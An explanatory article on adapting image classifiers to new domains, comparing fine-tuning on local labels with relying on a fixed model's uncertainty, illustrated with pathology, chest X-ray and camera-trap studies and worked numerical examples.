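# Adapting a classifier to a new domain: fine-tuning compared with relying on its uncertainty

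## Two ways to handle data unlike the training data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and tend to lose accuracy on inputs that differ from those examples. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. The source domain is the distribution of inputs and labels that the training data comes from, and the target domain is the new distribution on which people use the classifier. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift.

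Suppose a network has learned to find tumour on slides of thin, stained tissue from a few hospitals, and a new hospital, whose stains look different, starts to use it. The stain is usually haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a public test of this situation. Its version of the Camelyon17 dataset holds about 456,000 image patches, each 96 pixels square, taken from five hospitals' lymph-node slides of patients whose breast cancer may have spread. The task is to predict whether a patch contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that is not in the training set.

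Stains vary because laboratories differ in their protocols, reagent concentrations, tissue processing and scanners. This variation affects some models more than others. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) tested 306 models that predict a genetic feature of colorectal tumours, recolouring the test slides to imitate four staining conditions. A model's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The gap in AUC between a model's best and worst conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. The recolouring left the tissue structure intact, but real differences in preparation can alter it, so these figures may understate how much performance would change at a new hospital.

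The new hospital can fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on the hospital's own slides. This changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations. Alternatively, the hospital can keep the weights unchanged and use the probability the network assigns to each answer to decide which answers to accept, which to correct and which to pass to a pathologist.

### From a patch to a probability

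A network's earlier layers turn the pixels of a patch into features, a list of numbers that summarises the patch. The final layer combines the features into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into the classifier's predictive probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the logits are 2.0 for tumour and 0.6 for normal, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1.82, and the probability of tumour is 7.39 / 9.21, or 80%. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

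Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the true label. In the example, the loss is 0.22 if the pathologist's label is tumour and 1.62 if it is normal. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the expected loss is lowest only when the classifier's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the labels given the input. This is the reason to read softmax outputs as probabilities. But training averages the loss over the source domain, so it constrains the outputs very little for patches that the source hospitals never produce.

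Many pathology systems now take their features from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on unlabelled slides, and train only a small classifier on top. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) examined the features of 20 such models on Camelyon patches. A vote among each patch's nearest neighbours in feature space predicted whether the patch was tumour or normal with a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, and the same kind of vote predicted its hospital of origin with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. So the features encode the stain as well as the biology. If one source hospital supplied mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones, training would reward the classifier for using stain as a shortcut, which would fail at a hospital with a stain different from both.

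### How the new domain can differ

Write x for the patch and y for its label. A domain is then a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each kind of patch, p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given patch, p(y) is the share of each class, and p(x|y) is the distribution of appearances within a class. The standard types of shift change one factor in a pair, either p(x) and p(y|x) or p(y) and p(x|y), and leave the other fixed.

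In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, give the example of the same slides scanned on two different scanners, where the colours differ but the tissue and its diagnosis do not. The new hospital's stain is also covariate shift if a patch with a given look means the same thing everywhere, but this condition may not hold. If dark nuclei indicate tumour at the source hospitals but result from a strong dye at the new one, identical pixels warrant different probabilities, so p(y|x) has also changed.

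Even where the proviso holds, the network may be wrong on unfamiliar patches. The right answer for each patch has not changed, but the network learned answers only for the kinds of patches that the source hospitals supplied. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) make a similar point about patient populations in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. A predictor remains valid in principle when only the population changes, but there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

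In **label shift**, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Koh and colleagues balanced the classes in their dataset, so half of the patches contain tumour. Suppose that only one patch in ten does at the new hospital, though tumours look the same as before. If an appearance is four times as common among tumour patches as among normal ones, then by Bayes' rule a patch with that appearance has an 80% chance of being tumour in the dataset, but about a 31% chance at the new hospital. An operator who knows the new frequencies can correct for them without changing the model's weights.

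In **concept shift**, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same patch tends to get a different label. Hospitals may follow different annotation policies or grading scales, as Castro and colleagues point out, or one may rely on trainees and another on senior radiologists. Labels can also differ for reasons other than annotators' judgement. Jahanifar and colleagues note that if two hospitals treat the same disease differently, patients with identical slides can have different survival. Label shift also alters p(y|x), but only through the class frequencies, so simple arithmetic can correct it. Concept shift follows no such rule, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without assumptions about its cause. Correcting it may require reconciling the labels or redoing some of them.

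The new hospital may also send tissue from an **unseen class**, one that the training set did not contain. According to *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024), many breast datasets omit borderline lesions and rarer carcinomas because such cases are scarce or hard to annotate. Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the known classes, so a patch from an unseen class always gets a wrong label.

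Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs fall outside the training distribution because either their appearance or their class is new. Oh and colleagues argue that a system should flag every patch from an unseen class, but should flag a patch in an unfamiliar stain only if the network misclassifies it. A robust network would classify most of the unfamiliar stains correctly, so flagging all of them would make the system useless at a new hospital.

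Real shifts seldom occur alone. A new hospital may have a different stain, sicker patients and its own grading habits all at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that critics have faulted covariate shift and label shift, each taken alone, as too narrow for common adaptation problems. One response has been to model combinations of the two. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) note, about adaptation methods in general, that operators often do not know which shift they face. This matters because remedies are specific to the type of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a remedy for scanner differences will fail when the prevalence of the disease has changed instead.

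### Confidence and calibration

Anyone who wants to act on a classifier's probabilities needs them to mean something. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

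ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose the tumour classifier has labelled 200 patches. With two classes, its confidence in each label is at least 50%, so three equal bins can cover the range from 50% to 100%.

| Confidence | Patches | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–67% | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
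| 67–83% | 60 | 0.75 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 83–100% | 100 | 0.95 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. The lowest bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident. The formula takes absolute values, so these errors do not cancel. Comparing mean confidence (82%) with accuracy (76.5%) would show a gap of only 5.5 points.

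Classifiers are not always well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small network from the 1990s with a 110-layer network on the same set of photographs. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deep network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

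A low ECE can also mislead. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) observe in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier can achieve perfect calibration by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. On balanced tumour patches, it would return 50% every time, which would not help a pathologist decide which patches to check. Abstention, or declining to answer when confidence is below a threshold, works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

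The more important limitation for a new hospital is that calibration is defined over inputs and labels from a particular domain. A network that is calibrated on the source hospitals' patches may be badly calibrated on the new hospital's. Ideally, as Ovadia and colleagues put it, predictions would become more uncertain as the shift grows and accuracy falls, but the softmax formula does not ensure this.

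### Noisy labels and missing experience

A network may give a patch a probability of 55% because the patch is ambiguous and experts would disagree about it, or because the network has seen few patches like it, even though a pathologist would find it clear enough. Statisticians long treated uncertainty as nearly synonymous with probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) attributes the growing interest in separating these two cases to practical applications and their safety requirements.

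Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists sensor noise, wrong labels and disagreement among annotators as sources. More data of the same kind will not remove it, but *JUCAL* (2026) notes that additional features can reduce it by changing the problem, as when a laboratory applies another stain to an ambiguous slide.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned. It arises when the training set is small or lacks examples of some kinds of input, such as an unfamiliar stain. More training data should reduce it.

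A single network's softmax output does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The network may assign its top class a probability of 50% for an ambiguous patch in a familiar stain and 95% for a patch in a stain absent from its training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on what predictive uncertainty leaves out, cites earlier work for the claim that the spread of the softmax probabilities reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

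An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Researchers commonly use disagreement between the networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The average alone does not show this disagreement. For example, it is 50% if two networks both assign tumour a probability of 50%, and also if one assigns 90% and the other 10%.

The distinction is useful but less clear than textbooks suggest, because measures of epistemic uncertainty can conflict. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use these terms, considers a case where the evidence leaves only two possible models, each of which assigns probability 1 to a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain possible.

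*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data is collected in one way, but a single observation collected in another way removes it. The new hospital faces a similar problem. A handful of its own labelled slides may be enough to show how tumour looks in its stain, even though another million slides from the old hospitals may reveal nothing about this.

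### Changing the function or reading its outputs

The trained network computes a function f from a patch to a set of probabilities, and its weights determine f completely. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so replaces f with another function, g, which can give the same patch different probabilities. If the weights stay fixed, a given patch gets the same probabilities at every hospital, so the outputs at the new hospital differ from those at the old ones only because the patches differ.

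Under concept shift, the new hospital labels identical patches by a different rule. A fixed network still returns the same probabilities for those patches, so the probabilities cannot reveal the change. Covariate shift may be detectable from the network's outputs, because unfamiliar patches can produce unfamiliar outputs, but experiments are needed to determine whether confidence falls.

Operators can correct a network's probabilities without changing its weights. In temperature scaling, for instance, they divide all the logits by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax step. With a temperature of 2, logits of 2.0 and 0.6 become 1.0 and 0.3, and the probability of tumour falls from 80% to 67%, so the network still predicts tumour. But to choose the temperature, Guo and colleagues need labelled examples from outside the training set, and they assume that these come from the same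 distribution as the data to which the correction will apply.

The other qualification is that a system can use extra context without changing its weights. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of a network that matches images with text, distinguishes methods that update parameters from methods that accumulate evidence from earlier inputs or make fuller use of the current one. For example, a system with a memory of earlier patches can give the same patch different probabilities on different days.

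Methods that change the weights all replace f, but they differ in how many weights they change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Linear probing trains only a new final layer on top of frozen features. Test-time adaptation updates the model during use, from the unlabelled inputs that arrive, and the methods that *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares change only a subset of the parameters. Researchers also disagree about which part to freeze. *Decision Boundaries Matter* (2026) describes one method that freezes the final classifier and adapts the features, and others that freeze the features and move the boundary between the classes.

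Some researchers would fine-tune the network on the new hospital's own labelled slides, which they consider the only direct evidence of how its patches relate to its diagnoses. Others would adapt the network without labels, because they think expert labels are too scarce to wait for and the hospital's unlabelled slides contain enough structure to correct it. A third group would keep the weights fixed. They argue that operators do better to keep a network they have already tested, correct its probabilities where they can, and send the patches it is uncertain about to a pathologist.

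## The case for fine-tuning on labelled data from the new domain

Advocates of fine-tuning point out that a classifier can perform much worse in a new domain if it isn't retrained. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on small networks for medical images, took a skin-lesion classifier trained on images from Vienna and tested it on images from Barcelona without retraining. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas the classifier caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Ecologists have the same problem with camera traps, unattended cameras that photograph passing animals. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) concludes that almost any model moved to a new site will lose some accuracy.

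The main argument for fine-tuning is that unlabelled data cannot show where the classifier is wrong, because an error is a mismatch between the classifier's answer and the true label. Kouw and Loog (2018) point out in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that estimating the probability of a label given an input requires observing the two together. The source data contains such pairs, but they show only how inputs and labels were related in the source domain. On this view, a hospital adapting a classifier to its own image patches needs labels from its own pathologists.

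Labelled data can also teach a classifier distinctions that its existing classes don't cover. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) uses DeepFaune, an openly released European camera-trap classifier with a single class for all squirrels. In Britain the red squirrel is a protected native and the grey squirrel an invasive species, so conservationists need to tell them apart. With its weights fixed, DeepFaune cannot identify either species, however its operators interpret its probabilities.

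### A confident error that only labels reveal

Suppose the tumour classifier gives one group of patches with dark nuclei a 0.95 probability of being tumour. At the source hospitals, 95% of such patches were tumour, so the classifier was calibrated on them. The new hospital uses a stronger dye that also darkens healthy nuclei, so only 20% of patches with this appearance are tumour there, which is an example of concept shift.

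The network still labels every patch in the group "tumour", so it is right 20% of the time. If the hospital refers only patches with confidence below 0.90 to a pathologist, the pathologist will see none of these errors. A threshold of 0.96 would catch them, but it would also refer every patch that the network labels correctly with confidence 0.95.

Now a pathologist labels 50 patches drawn at random from the group and finds tumour in ten. The estimated rate is 10/50 = 0.20, and its standard error is

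√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.06

A rough 95% interval for the probability of a tumour runs from 0.09 to 0.31, far below the network's 0.95. Because the interval is also below one half, the hospital can reverse the label for this group, which raises accuracy on it from 20% to 80%. Every tumour in the group is then labelled "normal", but a hospital that knows the probability is 0.20 can instead send the whole group for review, which it had no reason to do when the network's probability was 0.95.

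Fine-tuning corrects the network's probabilities for a group of patches without anyone identifying the group first. For two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the tumour logit minus the normal logit is p − y, where p is the network's probability of tumour and y is 1 for a tumour patch and 0 for a normal one. If the network gives every patch in the group a tumour probability of 0.95 but only 20% are tumours, the average slope is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so each training step lowers p. The slope reaches zero when p = 0.20, and by then the average loss has fallen from 2.41 to 0.50.

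No method that uses only the inputs and the old network can find this error. Another hospital could have patches that look exactly the same and occur in the same proportions, but with tumour in 95% of the dark-nucleus group instead of 20%. A procedure that uses the source data, the old network and unlabelled patches would receive identical material from both hospitals, so it would have to label the group the same way at both, with no evidence favouring either label. Labelling the group "tumour" would be right 95% of the time at one hospital and 20% at the other, while labelling it "normal" would be right 5% and 80% of the time.

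Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if the operator knows the source distribution p(x, y) and the target input distribution p(x) exactly, they can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if some assumption about the shift leaves only one possible p(y|x) for the target.

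Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions of this kind, provided that under covariate shift the target inputs also occur in the source. Kouw and Loog accept that neither type of shift requires labelled data from both domains. But it is hard to know which assumption holds. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the same unlabelled data fits both. In a simpler version, half of the source patches are tumour, and dark nuclei appear in 80% of tumour patches and 20% of normal ones, so half of all source patches are dark. At the new hospital only 26% are dark. Under covariate shift, a dark patch still has an 80% chance of being tumour. But if the share of tumour has fallen to 10% and each class looks as before, the share of dark patches also comes to 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and a dark patch has only a 31% chance of being tumour. The classifier should therefore label a dark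 patch "tumour" in the first case and "normal" in the second. Labels for a few dozen dark patches would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

This argument rules out adaptation without labels only when no assumptions are made, so someone with good reason to believe in covariate shift can reject the conclusion. Advocates of fine-tuning reply that any such assumption is a claim about p(y|x), and that checking it requires labels.

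### The procedure

The first step is to collect labelled examples from the target domain and divide them into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. Dividing them at random is risky because one animal can trigger a burst of nearly identical photographs. If some of these are in the training set and others in the test set, the test will overstate the network's accuracy. Fergus therefore grouped images that came from the same capture event or looked nearly alike, and put each group entirely into one set, aiming for 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test. Keeping all of a patient's images in one set serves the same purpose for tissue slides.

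Fine-tuning starts from the weights the network learned on the source domain. If the classes are unchanged, the network can keep its final layer. Otherwise the operator replaces that layer with a randomly initialised one. Fergus, for example, replaced DeepFaune's output layer for European classes with one for 28 British classes.

Training then repeats a small correction to each weight w:

new w = w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

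The loss is the cross-entropy on the target labels, and η is the learning rate. A low rate keeps the network near its starting point, which matters when there are few labels and most of what the network has learned is still useful. A new final layer starts with random weights, so its errors are large at first and would cause large changes in the layers below. A common solution is to train the final layer alone, then train more of the network at a much lower rate. Fergus trained the new layer for five epochs (passes through the training set) at a rate of 0.001, then trained it together with the last four of the network's 24 main blocks at 0.00001.

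Fine-tuning settings vary between papers. For one family of networks, Wang and Breckon (2022), in *On Fine-Tuned Deep Features for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained the final layer at a learning rate of 0.01 and then all layers at 0.0001. They froze the mean and spread of internal signals that these networks store. *Sample‐Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC* fine-tuned on head and neck cancer slides for 15 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

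Keeping the version of the network that performs best on the validation set guards against overfitting, in which the network memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Stopping early also saves computation. Fergus allowed up to 40 epochs in the second phase but stopped once ten had passed without improvement on the validation set.

The last step is a test on target data that played no part in any of these choices. The source of that data matters. Fergus's final network was nearly perfect on held-out images from the project's own archive, but its accuracy was 90.6% on photographs from MammalWeb, a separate British citizen-science project. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the second also includes missed animals and false alarms on empty frames. Of the 21,640 candidate test images from MammalWeb, 1,039 were exact copies of images in the archive, and Fergus removed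 every sequence that contained one.

### How much of the network to change

With 1,024 features and two classes, linear probing trains only 2,048 weights. It can correct the dark-nucleus error if the frozen features already distinguish strongly dyed healthy nuclei from tumour nuclei, but it can't recover that difference if the earlier layers discard it.

Full fine-tuning can change the earlier layers too, so the network can learn new features. But in a large pathology model it adjusts hundreds of millions of weights, which makes it easy for the model to memorise a small training set. Fine-tuning can also distort features that are useful outside the new domain.

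Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies in between. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

W + γBA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is a small number called the rank. The scaling factor γ is fixed. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together contain 32,768 weights, about 3% of the 1,048,576 in W. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as before. LoRA can alter features throughout the network, but the correction to each matrix can act along at most r independent directions.

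Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, compared linear probes, LoRA fine-tuning and full training on a task in tumour grading, telling dividing cells from lookalikes. One of their datasets has 44,880 dividing cells and 27,965 lookalikes from 32 slides of a canine skin tumour. With all the training data, linear probes on six pathology foundation models reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85, and LoRA reached 0.84 to 0.88. Part of that gap may be because, of the two, only LoRA was trained on randomly altered copies of the images. A much smaller network, pretrained on ordinary photographs and then trained in full, reached 0.87. LoRA came close to its full-data performance with 10% of the labels.

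Updating more of a model's weights does not always help. *FoMoH* (2025) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning for models that predict illness from health records. Fine-tuning failed to improve two of the models on ischaemic stroke, a rare outcome, even with 100,000 training samples. In a second set of hospital records, it worsened predictions of stroke and of a liver disease. The paper gives overfitting to a limited number of labels as one possible explanation. Even a large training set may contain few positive cases, which the network needs in order to learn what the illness looks like.

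### Accuracy before and after

A chest X-ray study shows both the gains from local labels and the danger of having too few. Khan, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data*, trained classifiers on 17 public datasets and tested them on 3,031 labelled images from a Korean hospital. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on nine tenths of the hospital's images and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until every image had been tested. The table gives results for their best network. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the network correctly clears.

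| Condition | Local cases | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,312 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Pleural effusion | 422 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Tuberculosis | 318 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mass | 69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The tuberculosis results are the strongest evidence for using local labels. The network detected 89% of cases in the public test data but only 8% at the hospital, and fine-tuning raised that to 88%. The public collections held just 3,929 tuberculosis images, which Khan and colleagues duplicated many times to balance the classes, so the network had probably learned to recognise only a narrow range of the ways the disease can appear.

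With only ten pneumonia cases in the whole local set, however, the fine-tuned network stopped detecting pneumonia. The original network was hardly usable for this either, since only about 1% of its pneumonia alarms were correct, but a hospital that looked only at average performance would have missed the change. Khan and colleagues used the same decision thresholds before and after fine-tuning. Choosing new thresholds from the local labels might have recovered some of the lost sensitivity without changing the weights.

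Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune on 42,719 labelled animals, cropped from larger photographs, and tested it on 20,212 MammalWeb images. The original model gave the exact answer for 56.5% of the test images and the fine-tuned version for 90.6%, but much of this gap came from the original's coarser labels. When Fergus counted "squirrel" as correct for either species, and treated other coarse labels the same way, the original scored 91.4% and the fine-tuned version still scored 90.6%.

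The British labels gave the network the names that British users need, but there is no sign that they made it better at recognising animals. The test compared whole systems, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the labels. The fine-tuned classifier worked with a different animal detector, and that system reported an animal in 29.7% of the empty frames, compared with 11.3% for the original. The test also didn't settle whether the fine-tuned network can tell red squirrels from grey ones, because it included only three images of red squirrels, all from one sequence. The network classified all three as grey.

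The two studies suggest that labels help most where the old classifier is badly wrong or lacks the right classes. DeepFaune already recognised British animals well, so fine-tuning had little to correct apart from their names.

### The cost and shelf life of labels

Critics object that labels are slow and expensive to collect and soon go out of date. Advocates can answer the objection about cost, because a few labels may be enough. Fergus repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the training data, about 150 animals per class on average. Accuracy at the coarser labels was 90.1%, against 90.3% with all the data, and a run took about 46 minutes on one graphics processor. Fergus also cites an earlier project that used active learning, in which the model helps to choose the images that people label. It matched the best accuracy on a collection of 3.2 million images with 14,100 manual labels. Both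 ways of reducing labelling depend on a starting network with good features, and they do little for rare classes, because a hospital that sees only ten cases of pneumonia, for example, has no more to label.

An operator who keeps the weights fixed still needs either some labels from the new domain or an assumption about the shift to know whether the classifier still works. This follows from Garg and colleagues' result, which applies to the old classifier's accuracy. Fifty labels were enough to reveal the dark-nucleus error.

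Poor labels limit what fine-tuning can achieve. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) concerns a network that measures a fetus's head on ultrasound, so it outputs a length rather than a class. On a cheap handheld probe, its error against the hospital's records was 17.06 mm. Fine-tuning on two labelled images made the error significantly worse, while sixteen images reduced it to 15.69 mm. The labels were tracings of the head that differed from the records by 10.44 mm. A network that reproduced the tracings perfectly would therefore have reduced the error by only about 6.6 mm, and the best result achieved roughly a fifth of that reduction.

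The objection that labels go out of date has the most evidence. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) draws on images from 546 camera traps, with each camera's record divided into periods of about a month or more. The researchers started from BioCLIP 2, a network that can name species without local training. At 20 of the cameras, they fine-tuned it on all the labels available so far, tested it on the next period, and repeated this through the record. Accuracy, with each species counting equally, averaged 75.8% without fine-tuning and 53.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

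These labels were unbalanced as well as old. The two most common species supplied about 71% of the images at an average camera, so the network learned little about the others. Even with training labels from every period, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than no adaptation at 214 of the 546 cameras. Jeon and colleagues then switched to LoRA and a balanced loss, which multiplies each class's exponential in the softmax by the number of training images of that class. This factor accounts for how common each species is in the training data, so training raises the logits of common species less. Accuracy on the next period rose to 82.2%, above the unadapted network's.

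The same recipe reached 90.4% with labels from every period. Jeon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to changes between periods, such as new vegetation and migrating animals, though the network trained on every period also had more labels to learn from. At eight long-running cameras, they tried stopping the updates early. A network last updated after the first quarter of the periods scored 73.1% on later images, compared with 76.2% for the unadapted network and 84.9% for one updated throughout.

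Labelling is therefore a recurring expense at sites like these, and it would help to know when an update is worth paying for. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict this from the network's confidence and from its image features, but neither did better than random guessing.

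## The case for adapting to the new domain without labels

A hospital that cannot afford to keep labelling slides still produces unlabelled ones every day, and advocates of adapting without labels want to use them. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the target hospital to the Camelyon17 data, more than all the labelled patches from its five hospitals combined. Advocates can accept that unlabelled patches never reveal concept shift, because they expect tissue at the new hospital to look different but to receive mostly the same diagnoses. If so, the unlabelled patches are direct evidence of what has changed.

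### A limit on the error in the new domain

The best-known theory of when this can work comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write ε_S(h) for the error rate of a classifier h in the source domain and ε_T(h) for its error rate in the target domain. Suppose h belongs to some family of classifiers, such as all networks with a given structure. For tasks with two classes, they proved that

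ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The source error ε_S(h) is easy to estimate from labelled source data.

The divergence d measures how much the two sets of inputs differ, counting only differences that could affect this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other on some fraction of source patches and some fraction of target patches, and d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs. If some pair disagrees on 5% of source patches and 30% of target patches, d is at least 0.5. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so an operator can estimate d from unlabelled data.

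The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is small if one classifier could do well in both domains.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target patch, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on target patches. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on source patches. They can disagree on a source patch only if one of them is wrong, so the source rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound. With finite samples, the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled patches grows.

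To estimate a divergence in practice, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. For a simpler relative of d, the estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of that classifier's error rates on the two domains). If it assigns 5% of each hospital's patches to the wrong hospital, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8. The bound includes half of this, 0.9, so its upper limit on the tumour classifier's error at the new hospital is at least 90%, which is almost no guarantee. Such a result is likely in pathology, because Grisi and colleagues found that a patch's hospital can usually be identified from its features. The actual error may still be much lower, since many classifiers do far better than the bound guarantees.

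The larger difficulty is that λ includes a target error, which nobody can measure without target labels. In the earlier example, 95% of the patches with dark nuclei were tumour at the source hospitals and 20% at the new one. If these patches make up 10% of the patches in both domains, a classifier that labels them "tumour" is wrong on 5% of them in the source domain and 80% in the target domain, which adds 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.80) = 0.085 to the total error. Labelling them "normal" would add 0.115. So even if some classifier gets every other patch right, λ is 0.085. If 95% of the patches with dark nuclei were tumour at the new hospital too, λ would be only 0.01, but the unlabelled data would look the same.

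Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case for domain adaptation. Their example is a spam filter that a company trains on one group's email and then gives to a new user. Each user gets different email, but people generally agree on what is spam.

### Making the two domains look alike

If λ is small, the bound suggests finding features that make source and target patches hard to tell apart while keeping the source error low. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) does this with a method called DANN, which trains three parts at once. A feature extractor turns patches into features, a label predictor learns from the labelled source patches, and a domain classifier learns to tell from the features which domain a patch came from.

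A gradient reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient of the domain classifier's loss by −1 during backpropagation. Each training step therefore improves the domain classifier while changing the extractor to make the domains harder to tell apart. This pushes the extractor to discard the colour of the stain, which reveals the hospital, and to keep the shapes of the nuclei, which the label predictor depends on.

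Correlation alignment (CORAL) is simpler. It adds a penalty to the loss for differences between the source and target features in their means (average values) and covariances (how they vary together).

Neither penalty ensures that tumour patches from the new hospital get features similar to those of tumour patches from the old ones. The extractor could make the domains indistinguishable by giving the new hospital's normal patches the features of source tumours. This would reduce the divergence and the source error, but it would raise λ, which also depends on the features.

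Label shift makes such mistakes unavoidable. Suppose that half of the source patches are tumour but only a tenth of the new hospital's are. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must label the same share of patches as tumour in each. A classifier that is perfect on the source domain would therefore label half of the new hospital's patches as tumour, and it would be wrong on at least 40% of all the patches there.

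### Training on the network's own answers

Self-training treats the network's predictions for unlabelled patches as true labels. In the basic version, the operator sets a confidence threshold, turns each prediction above it into a pseudo-label, and continues training the network on these. If most of the confident predictions are right, the network can learn from them what tumour looks like in the new stain, which may help it classify the patches it was unsure about. Confident errors, such as those on the dark nuclei, also become pseudo-labels, so the network is trained to repeat them.

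Two refinements train on altered copies of each image. In FixMatch, the network predicts a label for a slightly altered copy, then trains to give the same label to a heavily altered one. Noisy Student updates its pseudo-labels much less often. It trains a teacher network fully on the labelled data, uses the teacher to label the unlabelled images, and trains a student network on both sets before producing new pseudo-labels.

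Self-supervised pre-training uses the new hospital's images without relying on the old classifier's predictions. One method, SwAV, sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put differently altered versions of an image into the same cluster. Once the network has learned to represent the new hospital's tissue, the operator trains it on the labelled source patches to recognise tumours.

### Results on realistic shifts

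In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues tested these methods on WILDS 2.0, which added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. Earlier tests had mostly used artificial shifts, such as from photographs to sketches. WILDS covers practical tasks, including identifying animals in camera-trap photographs and predicting the properties of molecules. The researchers left the labelled training and test sets unchanged so they could compare each method with standard training on the source labels alone. They ran more than 600 experiments.

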